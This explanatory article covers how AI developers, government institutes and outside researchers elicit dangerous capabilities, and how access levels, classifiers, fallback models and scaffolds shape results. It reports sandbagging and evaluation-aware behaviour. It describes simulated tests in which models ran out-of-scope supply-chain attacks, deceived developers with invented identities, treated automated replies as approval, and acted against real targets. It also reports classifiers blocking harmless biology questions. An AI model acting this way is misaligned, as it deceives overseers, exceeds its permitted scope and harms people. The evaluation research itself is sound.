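# Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities from outside and inside the companies that build them

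## What capability elicitation is and why access matters

Capability elicitation means drawing out the best performance an AI model can reach on a task, using better prompts, tools, more computing power or further training. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers do it mainly to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, attack computer systems or automate AI research. Their findings depend partly on their access to the model, so two competent testers with different access can reach opposite conclusions about it.

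OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 shows how this happens. Gpt-oss is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves) and run, inspect or retrain it. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues gave different versions of the model the same long-form questions about creating biological threats (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The public version scored zero because it refused to answer. The team then trained a version to comply with unsafe requests, and it almost never refused. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), such versions seemed able to pull together relevant information on all five stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to release. When the team also trained a version on biological material and web browser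 use, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

Deeper access revealed almost nothing in the same study's cybersecurity tests, though it had revealed a great deal in biology. The public version never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Extra training on hacking puzzles raised the score on professional-level puzzles only within the margin of error, and no version completed a simulated network attack without hints. It would have been hard to know about this difference between the two fields without testing both.

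The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the model could do for someone who tried harder or had more access. Because of this gap, a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the testers elicited them is really a claim about "a testing configuration", as *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, puts it.

### Capability, propensity and thresholds

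A capability is something a model can do, while a propensity is something it tends to do. When the public version of gpt-oss refused the biology questions, it displayed a propensity, and the refusal didn't show whether the model could answer them. The distinction is not always this clear. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research admits that it has no precise way to draw it. It settles for a practical definition, in which a capability evaluation sets an upper limit on how badly a given model will score on some measure of risk in a given deployment. The evaluator picks the measure (say, the number of hidden vulnerabilities a coding model inserts into company software per month), builds a similar but safer task, gets the best performance out of the model on it, and extrapolates from the result to the real risk.

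A model's capability and propensity both affect how likely harm is, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, recommends assessing both. For deliberate misuse, though, capability matters most, because the person misusing the model supplies the intent. The remaining part of propensity is the model's tendency to refuse, which counts as a safeguard. Safeguards are whatever keeps a deployed model from giving harmful help, including trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and checks on accounts. To measure capability without interference from refusals, testers often use a helpful-only model, which was never trained to refuse or has lost its refusals through later training.

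Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which covers the automation of AI research. The Singapore Consensus lists others, including radiological and nuclear knowledge, manipulation, deception and unconstrained autonomy. For each area it tracks, a developer may set a warning threshold, a capability level at which it has said it will add protections or reassess the risk. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" towards creating known biological threats. Uplift is how much better people do with the model's help than without it. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI is committed to safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

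OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the gpt-oss results and concluded that even the specially trained versions fell short of High, which contributed to the decision to publish the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* records that developers have since placed several closed models at High for biology or cybersecurity and added safeguards. Some developers also warned that their tests could not rule out harmful capabilities, which is a weaker claim than saying they had found them.

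### Kinds of access

The usual terms for levels of access come from software security. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and added a category for information outside the model.

| Access | What the tester can do | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Question sets, practical tasks, attempts to get past refusals |
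| Grey-box | Also see or control some internals, such as token probabilities or limited fine-tuning | More precise estimates of performance, and a search for abilities that prompts miss |
| White-box | Read and change the weights and internal state, and train the model freely | Unrestricted training and study of internal mechanisms |
| Outside-the-box | Read the company's data, code, documentation and internal test results | Checks on the company's claims, and tests aimed at likely weak points |

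Researchers disagree about where fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on chosen examples or rewards, belongs in this scheme. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also propose a three-level scale of evaluator access, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They treat training on the tester's own data as grey-box and reserve the white-box label for testers who can also set the training objective. They count queries to a helpful-only model as black-box access, so the label "black-box" in an evaluation report describes what the tester could do with the model but not which version the tester received.

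### Why a test result is a lower bound

If a model completes a task, it can do the task. The tester has to exclude shortcuts first: Wallace and colleagues blocked websites that held solutions to their hacking puzzles, since a model that looks up the answer has shown only that it can search. With that done, success is proof, at least for the task in the test. (Most such tasks are harmless stand-ins for the dangerous one, so a further inference still separates the score from the danger.)

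Failure is much harder to interpret than success. The model may lack the ability, or it may have refused. It may have needed a tool that the tester did not provide, or a better scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Many failures in the gpt-oss cybersecurity tests occurred because the model mismanaged its time, mishandled its tools or dropped promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. A model may also need more attempts. The standard score in the gpt-oss tests counts a puzzle as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles with 367 attempts at each. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker searching published code at leisure, but would probably deter one who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

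Redwood Research adds causes that come from what the model learned in training. A model may keep some aversion to harmful tasks even after its developer has trained it only to be helpful. It may imitate how a human would attempt a task when a less human strategy would work better. Or it may sandbag, meaning it performs below its ability on a test, either by its own choice or because someone trained it to.

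*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) presents a mathematical model of sandbagging in which an examinee can exactly reproduce the behaviour of a system that lacks the ability being tested. Behaviour alone then sets no upper limit on capability unless one assumes that the examinee cooperates. Test results can also understate capability without sandbagging. OpenAI cautioned that its own hacking results "likely represent lower bounds" because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially.

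Under Redwood's definition, a capability evaluation gives an upper bound on what a model can do, but the measurement itself gives only a lower bound. Developers need an upper bound when deciding whether to release a model, because they want to know that it cannot do more than a certain amount of harm. Getting from the lower bound to an upper one requires an argument that the testers tried at least as hard as anyone else will and that the model did not hold back, usually with a safety margin added. The strength of that argument depends largely on the testers' access to the model.

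### Three questions that need different access

People who ask whether a model is dangerous may have different situations in mind. They may want to know what the public could do with the deployed product, or what someone could do with the weights after stealing them or downloading them from a developer that publishes them. Or they may be worried about what the model could do inside the company that built it, possibly months before release.

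There is a good case that black-box testing is enough for a deployed product. The tester sends inputs and reads outputs, as a user does, and users can't benefit from an ability that no input can bring out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the results of such an audit are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. Queries are also easy to repeat, and the method works for any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. A tester who studied only the weights might overstate the danger to the public by finding knowledge that the product's filters reliably keep from users.

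This argument shows that black-box testers are examining the right thing, but they may still not test it thoroughly enough. A few evaluators with a few weeks cannot match the public's ingenuity. The Singapore Consensus cites a competition in which participants found over 60,000 successful exploits against the guardrails of 19 production systems. Casper and colleagues object more generally that the space of possible inputs is too large to cover, so testers have to guess which inputs matter. More testers and more time reduce that problem, and may help more here than access to the weights would.

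Black-box testing measures a model in its released configuration, which is a defect when an adversary holds the weights and can discard that configuration. *Guardrails Under Test*, an analysis from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, contrasts closed and open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can see who uses it and for what, and can restrict or withdraw it, whereas anyone with enough computing power can adapt and redistribute an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. The public version of gpt-oss scored zero on the biology questions, which was accurate for the product as released but close to worthless as a forecast of what a determined downloader would get. Wallace and colleagues therefore imagined an adversary with real expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could retrain one. They retrained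 the model as that adversary would, a test that requires training access.

The question about weights has also become more pressing for capabilities that first appear in closed models. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

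Inside the company, a model may run without the product's filters, with more computing power and with permissions that no customer has. It may also cause harm through its own actions, with no malicious user involved. For these risks, an outside tester who queries the public product is examining the wrong system, and even a copy of the weights would not show which permissions the company's internal agents hold or who reviews their work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the autonomous capabilities of AI models, has published guidance on what the public would need to learn about internal AI development, including whether a developer's agents could do serious harm undetected and how much automation is speeding up the company's own research. Answering these questions requires the company's records and staff, and is becoming harder to put off until release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice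 for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

### Bounding people and bounding inputs

Redwood Research separates two purposes of elicitation that use much the same techniques and that people easily run together.

Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could get from a model by prompting it, building tools around it or retraining it. The evaluators stand in for the adversary, so the test's reliability depends on how their labour and skill compare with the adversary's. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists. If such a team fails to get dangerous help out of a model, lone terrorists probably would too, but only while circumstances stay the same, which they rarely do because researchers keep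 publishing better techniques. A developer that keeps its weights secure can repeat the test every few months and respond to what it finds. Once the weights are published, the developer in effect has to bound the future efforts of the whole research community, and Redwood doubts that anyone can do that.

Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses the possibility that some input in real use will unlock dangerous behaviour that never appeared in testing, whether or not anyone intends it. The main worry is a model that sandbags during the evaluation and performs at full strength afterwards. Adding contractors does not help much, because the obstacle is the model's behaviour under test. Evaluators have to ask whether training would have removed the habit that lowers the score. Helpful-only training would probably remove an aversion to harmful tasks, because the aversion would show up across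 many tasks. But sandbagging could be confined to the few tests that matter most, and ordinary training might then never affect it.

Redwood's author thought that the models of the time were barely capable of such selective underperformance, and that prompting a helpful-only model would therefore be enough. That assumption is less safe now, because the Singapore Consensus reports that some frontier systems recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw so much of this in one of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 models that it judged that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Apollo's conclusion was about propensities and does not show that the model also hid capabilities. But it does mean that evaluators now have to make the case that a model is cooperating, which they could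 once assume.

### Who does the testing

Developers do much of the testing themselves and have the deepest access to their own models. They also have a commercial interest in the results, which is one reason others want to check them.

Two government institutes work on models from several companies. AISI, a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no legal power to compel companies to share their models. It relies on the developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The work also carries risks. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of them took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation could resume.

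The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

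The two institutes sometimes work together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July. During such an interval, a tester without a special agreement can only query the model, even though anyone will soon be able to retrain it.

Nonprofits such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, usually work by arrangement with a developer. For gpt-oss, SecureBio tested the retrained model directly. SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang also reviewed OpenAI's method, based on a draft paper, non-public details of the training data and a one-hour question session. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts access and free use of models.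 Of the 15 evaluation reports on its list, 12 are labelled "Partnership". The other three had no company involvement, and all cover DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese model families whose weights anyone can download.

Everyone else, including academics and independent researchers, can do anything they like with an open-weight model, but they can test a closed one only after its release, using a public account for the product. Charnock and colleagues note that, as a result, the product's guardrails can hide how capable the underlying model is, and rate limits on queries may leave too few results for a statistically meaningful answer.

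## What stands between a public user and the model

Researchers with only a public account are testing a product, and the model is one part of it. The company adds instructions to each question, filters the exchange, decides which model will answer and keeps a record of who asked. Most of these layers lower the score on a test of dangerous capabilities. Others make the score less certain, and a few can change it without leaving a trace in the answer.

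### From the keyboard to the weights

When a researcher types a virology question into a chat application, the application first adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company writes and the user usually can't see. A company can change how its product behaves by editing this text alone. When Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models, it found that some of their responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company largely dealt with the problem by changing its chat product's system prompt, and left the retraining for future models.

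An instruction to avoid a subject lowers a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities. A system prompt can also raise the score, for instance by telling the model about a search tool. Public users mostly have to guess whether a failure to answer comes from an instruction or from a lack of ability, but Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who know the system prompt may be able to tell.

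Separate AI systems called classifiers then examine the request for signs of misuse. They can stop the main model from responding, and may also check its answer. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Anthropic reported at the launch in June 2026 that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but someone measuring dangerous capabilities will spend most of their time in such sessions. When Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests with the classifiers set to block, Fable 5 made no progress.

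The classifiers also catch harmless questions. Anthropic chose to cover most requests related to biology and chemistry at first so that it could release the model sooner. The blogger thezvi found the range of affected biology questions comically broad at times (*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). This is a problem for testers who replace a dangerous task with a safe one of similar difficulty, because the safe task may not reach the model either.

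If the request does get through, the model itself may refuse. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so they apply however the request arrives, but they need not be equally strict for everyone. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, so that it can make the model's refusals more cautious for users flagged as potentially high risk. Another safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations. A tester who sends hundreds of questions about pathogens looks much like a high-risk user. Two testers asking the same questions could therefore get different scores, and one tester's score could fall during the test.

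### When a weaker model answers

When a Fable 5 classifier triggers in one of Anthropic's own applications, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the application tells the user. Anthropic reports that, because of this fallback, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. A tester who overlooked the notices would conclude that the new model was no better at hacking than the old one. Without the classifiers, the same weights scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws.

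Users are notified of that switch, but Fable 5's first safeguard against the development of competing AI models gave them no warning, according to the blogger drkpxl in *Claude Fable 5*. It made the model less effective on such tasks by altering its prompt or its internal processing. An anonymous wiki, jc-aiwiki, reports that Anthropic estimated in the original system card that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Both accounts are second-hand, but the changelog in Anthropic's current system card confirms that the company altered the safeguard within two days of the launch and that the safeguard now triggers a fallback to an Opus model. According to drkpxl, the change followed an outcry from researchers.

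Only a tiny share of traffic was affected, but it might well have included requests from an outside group testing whether Fable 5 could automate AI research. If so, the group's scores would have been too low, and it could not have told this from the answers.

### What a tester cannot read or repeat

Public users usually don't see the model's raw chain of thought, its unedited reasoning. This doesn't change the score, but it removes one way to find out why the model failed.

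Token probabilities are often missing too. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then selects one. If a tester can read these probabilities, a single multiple-choice question may show that the model gave the right answer a probability of 2%. Otherwise the tester has to ask repeatedly and count the successes. With a success probability of *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a tester needs about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a 2% ability at least once. Reading the probabilities helps less with models that reason at length before they answer, because the probability of the final answer then depends on the preceding reasoning. Companies have a reason to withhold the probabilities, since people can use them to work out internal details such as a model's size, as Charnock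 and colleagues point out.

Rate limits and prices restrict how many questions a tester can ask. If a model answers half of all questions correctly, a sample of 100 questions measures that rate to within about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes 400 questions. These limits make rare successes easy to miss, but they don't bias the average score.

On long tasks, a small budget directly lowers a model's score. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in November, took a median of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens to break in, at a cost of $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five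 hours* reported that it succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. A tester who stopped every run after five hours would have recorded 12 failures. The older GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. A funded laboratory can manage these sums, but they add up quickly for an academic who wants to compare several models and repeat each test.

A test repeated later may produce a higher or lower score because the product has changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the figures published at launch. An outside researcher who compares scores from spring and autumn may therefore be comparing two different models with the same name. The filters change as well. Anthropic said that it hoped to narrow Fable 5's biology classifiers, which would raise the biology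 scores that outsiders measure even if the weights stayed the same. Access can also stop for a while, as it did when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before making them available again.

Finally, the company can suspend the tester's account. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI monitors all work in which the released GPT-6 Astra uses tools, though to catch harmful actions by the model itself. A thorough test of dangerous capabilities can look like an attack in such records. If a suspension cuts the test short, the unanswered questions are probably the most sensitive ones, and the score on the rest is weak evidence of how the model would do on them.

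### The chat product and the programming interface

Most systematic testing uses the programming interface, or API, through which a developer's software sends requests to the model. The API removes only some of the layers between a public user and the model.

| Layer | Chat product | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company's own | The tester's own |
| Tools and scaffold | Chosen by the company | Chosen by the tester |
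| Trained refusals | Present | Present |
| Classifiers | Present | Present |
| Result when a Fable 5 classifier triggers | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice | A block with a stated reason, unless the developer has opted in to fallback |
| Raw reasoning | Usually hidden or summarised | Usually hidden or summarised |
| Token probabilities | Not shown | Available for some models only |
| Limits on use | Allowance set by the subscription | Rate limits and payment per token |
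| Records and account checks | Present | Present |

The API is usually the better choice for a tester. The tester controls the instructions and tools, and can see which Fable 5 requests Anthropic blocked and the category of reason for each block. If the tester opts in to fallback, the data returned with the answer record the switch. Software can count these blocks and switches more easily than it can count on-screen notices.

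The interface does not give access to the bare model, though people sometimes speak as if it did. Refusals and classifiers, the layers that matter most for questions about weapons or hacking, are present in both columns. A model that scores badly in the chat product because of the company's system prompt may do better through the interface, but switching to the interface alone won't help if a classifier caused the bad score.

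### Verified access

The company removes particular layers for some users. Through verified-access programmes, it gives selected people or organisations a less restricted version after checking who they are and what they want to do.

Anthropic's programme uses two products with the same weights. Fable 5 is the public version, with all the classifiers. Mythos 5 has safeguards lifted in some areas, and at launch Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, which it runs with the US government. Organisations that already had the previous restricted model could move to Mythos 5. Anthropic also planned a wider programme that cybersecurity organisations could apply to, and a separate one for a small number of life-science researchers. The researchers would get a model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity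 ones.

A Glasswing partner can therefore measure how well the model finds and exploits software flaws, which is impossible with Fable 5. A vetted biologist could do the same for biology. But neither gets quite the access Anthropic's own evaluators had, because many of the company's biology tests used a helpful-only version, with the trained refusals removed as well.

OpenAI's counterpart for cybersecurity is called Trusted Access for Cyber. In early November 2026, OpenAI allowed only vetted security teams to use its most capable cybersecurity model. Two weeks later it put GPT-6.2 on general sale with comparable capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*. OpenAI had tightened the default restrictions on the public version, and wider access required an additional security review. The article's conclusion that attackers could now use the same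 tools as defenders goes too far, because not every customer could use all of the model's capabilities.

These programmes are mainly for people who want to use a capability, such as a company defending its network or a laboratory developing a therapy. An academic who wants to find out how dangerous the model is does not obviously fit either description. The programmes let more people outside the company see the stronger version at work, but they do not give independent evaluators a right to test it.

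### When the tested model is not the public one

The public could not have checked AISI's published finding on GPT-6 Astra, because AISI tested the model before its release and with the cybersecurity classifiers switched off. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. The test was a simulation. Nobody had asked the model for such an attack, and the software it targeted was outside the permitted scope of the exercise. GPT-6 Astra still completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs, and the still older GPT-5.5 never did.

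In these runs, GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission before an attack, and an automated reply left the decision to the model. It sometimes treated that reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

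The public release refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. Anyone repeating the experiment with a public account would probably have seen no completed attacks. That result would have been useful evidence about the product, but would not have shown whether the model had kept to its instructions or a safeguard had stopped it. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could both have scored zero, even though they behaved very differently in AISI's test.

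AISI's figure also isn't a forecast of real use. The institute said the test's main limitation was that the model may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The institute also thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

AISI routinely tests versions of models that the public can't get. In July 2026 it disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity classifiers for a test, which OpenAI said was done to measure the model's underlying capability. The test led AISI to pause its riskiest cyber evaluations. Agents acted against real targets in 10 of the test's 122 runs, and AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model was commercially available in the configuration AISI used, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*.

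A member of the public comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra could reasonably have concluded that the newer model was worse at cybersecurity, although it did better in one of OpenAI's internal tests. In that test, on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the new model was less useful than the old one for permitted cybersecurity work because its default restrictions were stricter.

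The versions that AISI tested on the Zero Energy network also had their safeguards disabled. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and that the public version had stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That is a fair point about the risk from ordinary customers, but it does not change the finding about what the model can do. AISI said its results showed minimum capabilities. However, the test was easier than a real attack in some respects: no human defenders were watching, AISI had turned off one Windows protection, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

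Anthropic's statement about biological and chemical weapons raises the same problem. In June 2026 it said that "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, though much less clearly than earlier models did. Part of the evidence came from a 16-hour exercise in which biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Six teams are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that the model made up for missing expertise.

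A Fable 5 customer could not have repeated that exercise, because requests about biology mostly went to Opus 4.8. The customer could have learned that the classifiers were hard to get past. Anthropic's external bug bounty found no universal way past them in more than 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. The customer could also have tested Fable 5 on ordinary programming or document analysis, where it performs practically the same as Mythos 5. Strong results there would be a reason to suspect strength in biology too, but they can't show how much the model would help someone develop a weapon.

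### Telling refusal, inability and fallback apart

Some refusals are obvious because the model says it won't help. In a partial refusal, the model gives a general answer without the dangerous details, as would a model that didn't know them. A fallback model may give a fluent but wrong answer, as a strong model might when a question is too hard for it. A grader who only marks answers right or wrong gives all of these responses zero.

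The simplest remedy is to count refusals and blocks separately. SecureBio did this when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release, with the production classifiers off. It reported that the model correctly answered 57.8% of the questions it did not refuse on VCT, a set of virology questions. This method avoids treating a refusal as ignorance, but it measures the model's overall ability only if the refused questions were as hard as the others.

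A tester can avoid that assumption by reporting a range. A model that refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly has a raw score of 36% and a refusal-corrected score of 60%. Its true score is 36% if it would have got all the refused questions wrong, and 76% if it would have got them all right. In general, with a refused share *r* and an accuracy *a* on the rest, the true score lies between (1 − *r*)*a* and (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*. The range widens as refusals increase, and a model that refuses everything could have any true score from 0 to 100%.

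Public users can also read the notices and refusal categories that the product returns. They can run the same test on the known fallback model, and a close match between the two scores suggests that this weaker model supplied the answers. They can give the model harmless questions that need similar knowledge. If the classifiers let those questions through and the model answers them correctly, a refusal or a filter becomes a more likely explanation for failure on the sensitive ones. Repeating a fixed set of ordinary questions on different days may reveal an update. None of these checks would reliably expose a safeguard that silently reduced performance only on sensitive tasks.

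Companies and their invited testers can check more directly by running the same test on a helpful-only version with the classifiers off. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, models had to predict how viruses that infect bacteria would evolve. Lower scores were better, and 9.40 was the provisional warning level. GPT-6 Astra scored 13.13 and a helpful-only model scored 12.58, so refusals can explain only a small part of the gap between Astra's score and the warning level. In another test, on which proteins would bind to a target, both versions scored zero, so refusals probably weren't the reason there either. The comparison doesn't explain why the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%.

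Even a helpful-only model may not show its full capabilities. Anthropic found that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5 showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the harmful or dual-use biology tasks, but thought this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

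## How far prompts, tools and computing budget can go without training

Even without refusals or filters, a model can score badly because the tester used it poorly. Anyone with access to an interface can change the prompt, tools and computing budget, and these choices account for much of the elicitation gap.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares such methods by how much more computing power would be needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the help of a technique, and an unaided model would need compute *C′* to match it, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*. Most of the techniques surveyed had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than running their own experiments,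 often could calculate only a lower bound, and had little confidence in any single figure. A gain of 5 on one benchmark also doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with five times the compute, because a technique may help only with certain tasks, as a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic.

### Prompts, reasoning and tools

The simplest method is to put a few solved problems in the prompt. These show the model what kind of answer the tester wants, and it continues the pattern. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 26 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and less on other benchmarks. Because the prompt was longer, each answer took 5 to 50 times as much computing. Models now get much more training in following instructions, so worked examples probably help less than they did.

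A tester can also ask the model to reason step by step before it answers, which gives it more computation and lets later steps build on earlier ones. Davidson and colleagues put the gain above 9 on many benchmarks, with about ten times the computation of a direct answer. Developers have since trained models to reason this way by default, and often let users choose how much effort the model puts into it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, under one test set-up, the model scored 17.5% on a set of puzzle games at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. More reasoning did not always help, since the model scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off.

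Tools make up for things a language model does poorly on its own. The model writes a request in an agreed format, software carries it out, and the result comes back as text. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, could use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, among other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and about 20 times the training compute, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. Toolformer needed a little fine-tuning to use its tools, which took about 0.1% of its original training compute. Current commercial models can already call tools, so a tester only has to connect them. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols.

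### Scaffolds, and one model with two scores

The scaffold controls what input the model gets at each step, what information it keeps from earlier steps and when it stops. Some scaffolds also divide a task among several copies of the model. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 10 for one such system on a programming benchmark, at about 80 times the usual running cost.

A scaffold can also hold a model back. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. It does not test dangerous capabilities. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs compared with a human. In results from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness on the same day.

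With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, although ARC Prize can't read it. When the conversation gets long, the adapter replaces older material with a shorter version (compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (score and rounded cost) | Provider Adapter (score and rounded cost) |
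|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap remains when the settings match, at 36 percentage points for maximum effort and 45 for high effort. Extra spending can't explain the gap either, because the higher-scoring runs cost less.

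Since the weights were the same, the difference must come from the harness. A tester who had used only the Standard harness could easily have blamed the model's reasoning for a weakness that came largely from lost memory. OpenAI offers both features to ordinary API users, so testers can correct this mistake without special access.

We can't infer much from the size of the gap about how far a better scaffold would raise scores in biology or hacking. Memory probably matters a lot in a long network attack, where a password found early may be useful hours later, but hardly at all for a single virology question. AISI already uses compaction in its long cyber tests, so its results should include some of this benefit. The gap also doesn't make the Standard harness a bad test. ARC Prize uses it to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and believes that a future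 artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way.

News coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admitted that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

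### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Testers often let a model try a task several times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, as in the earlier calculation for rare answers.

A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a 90% chance in 22.

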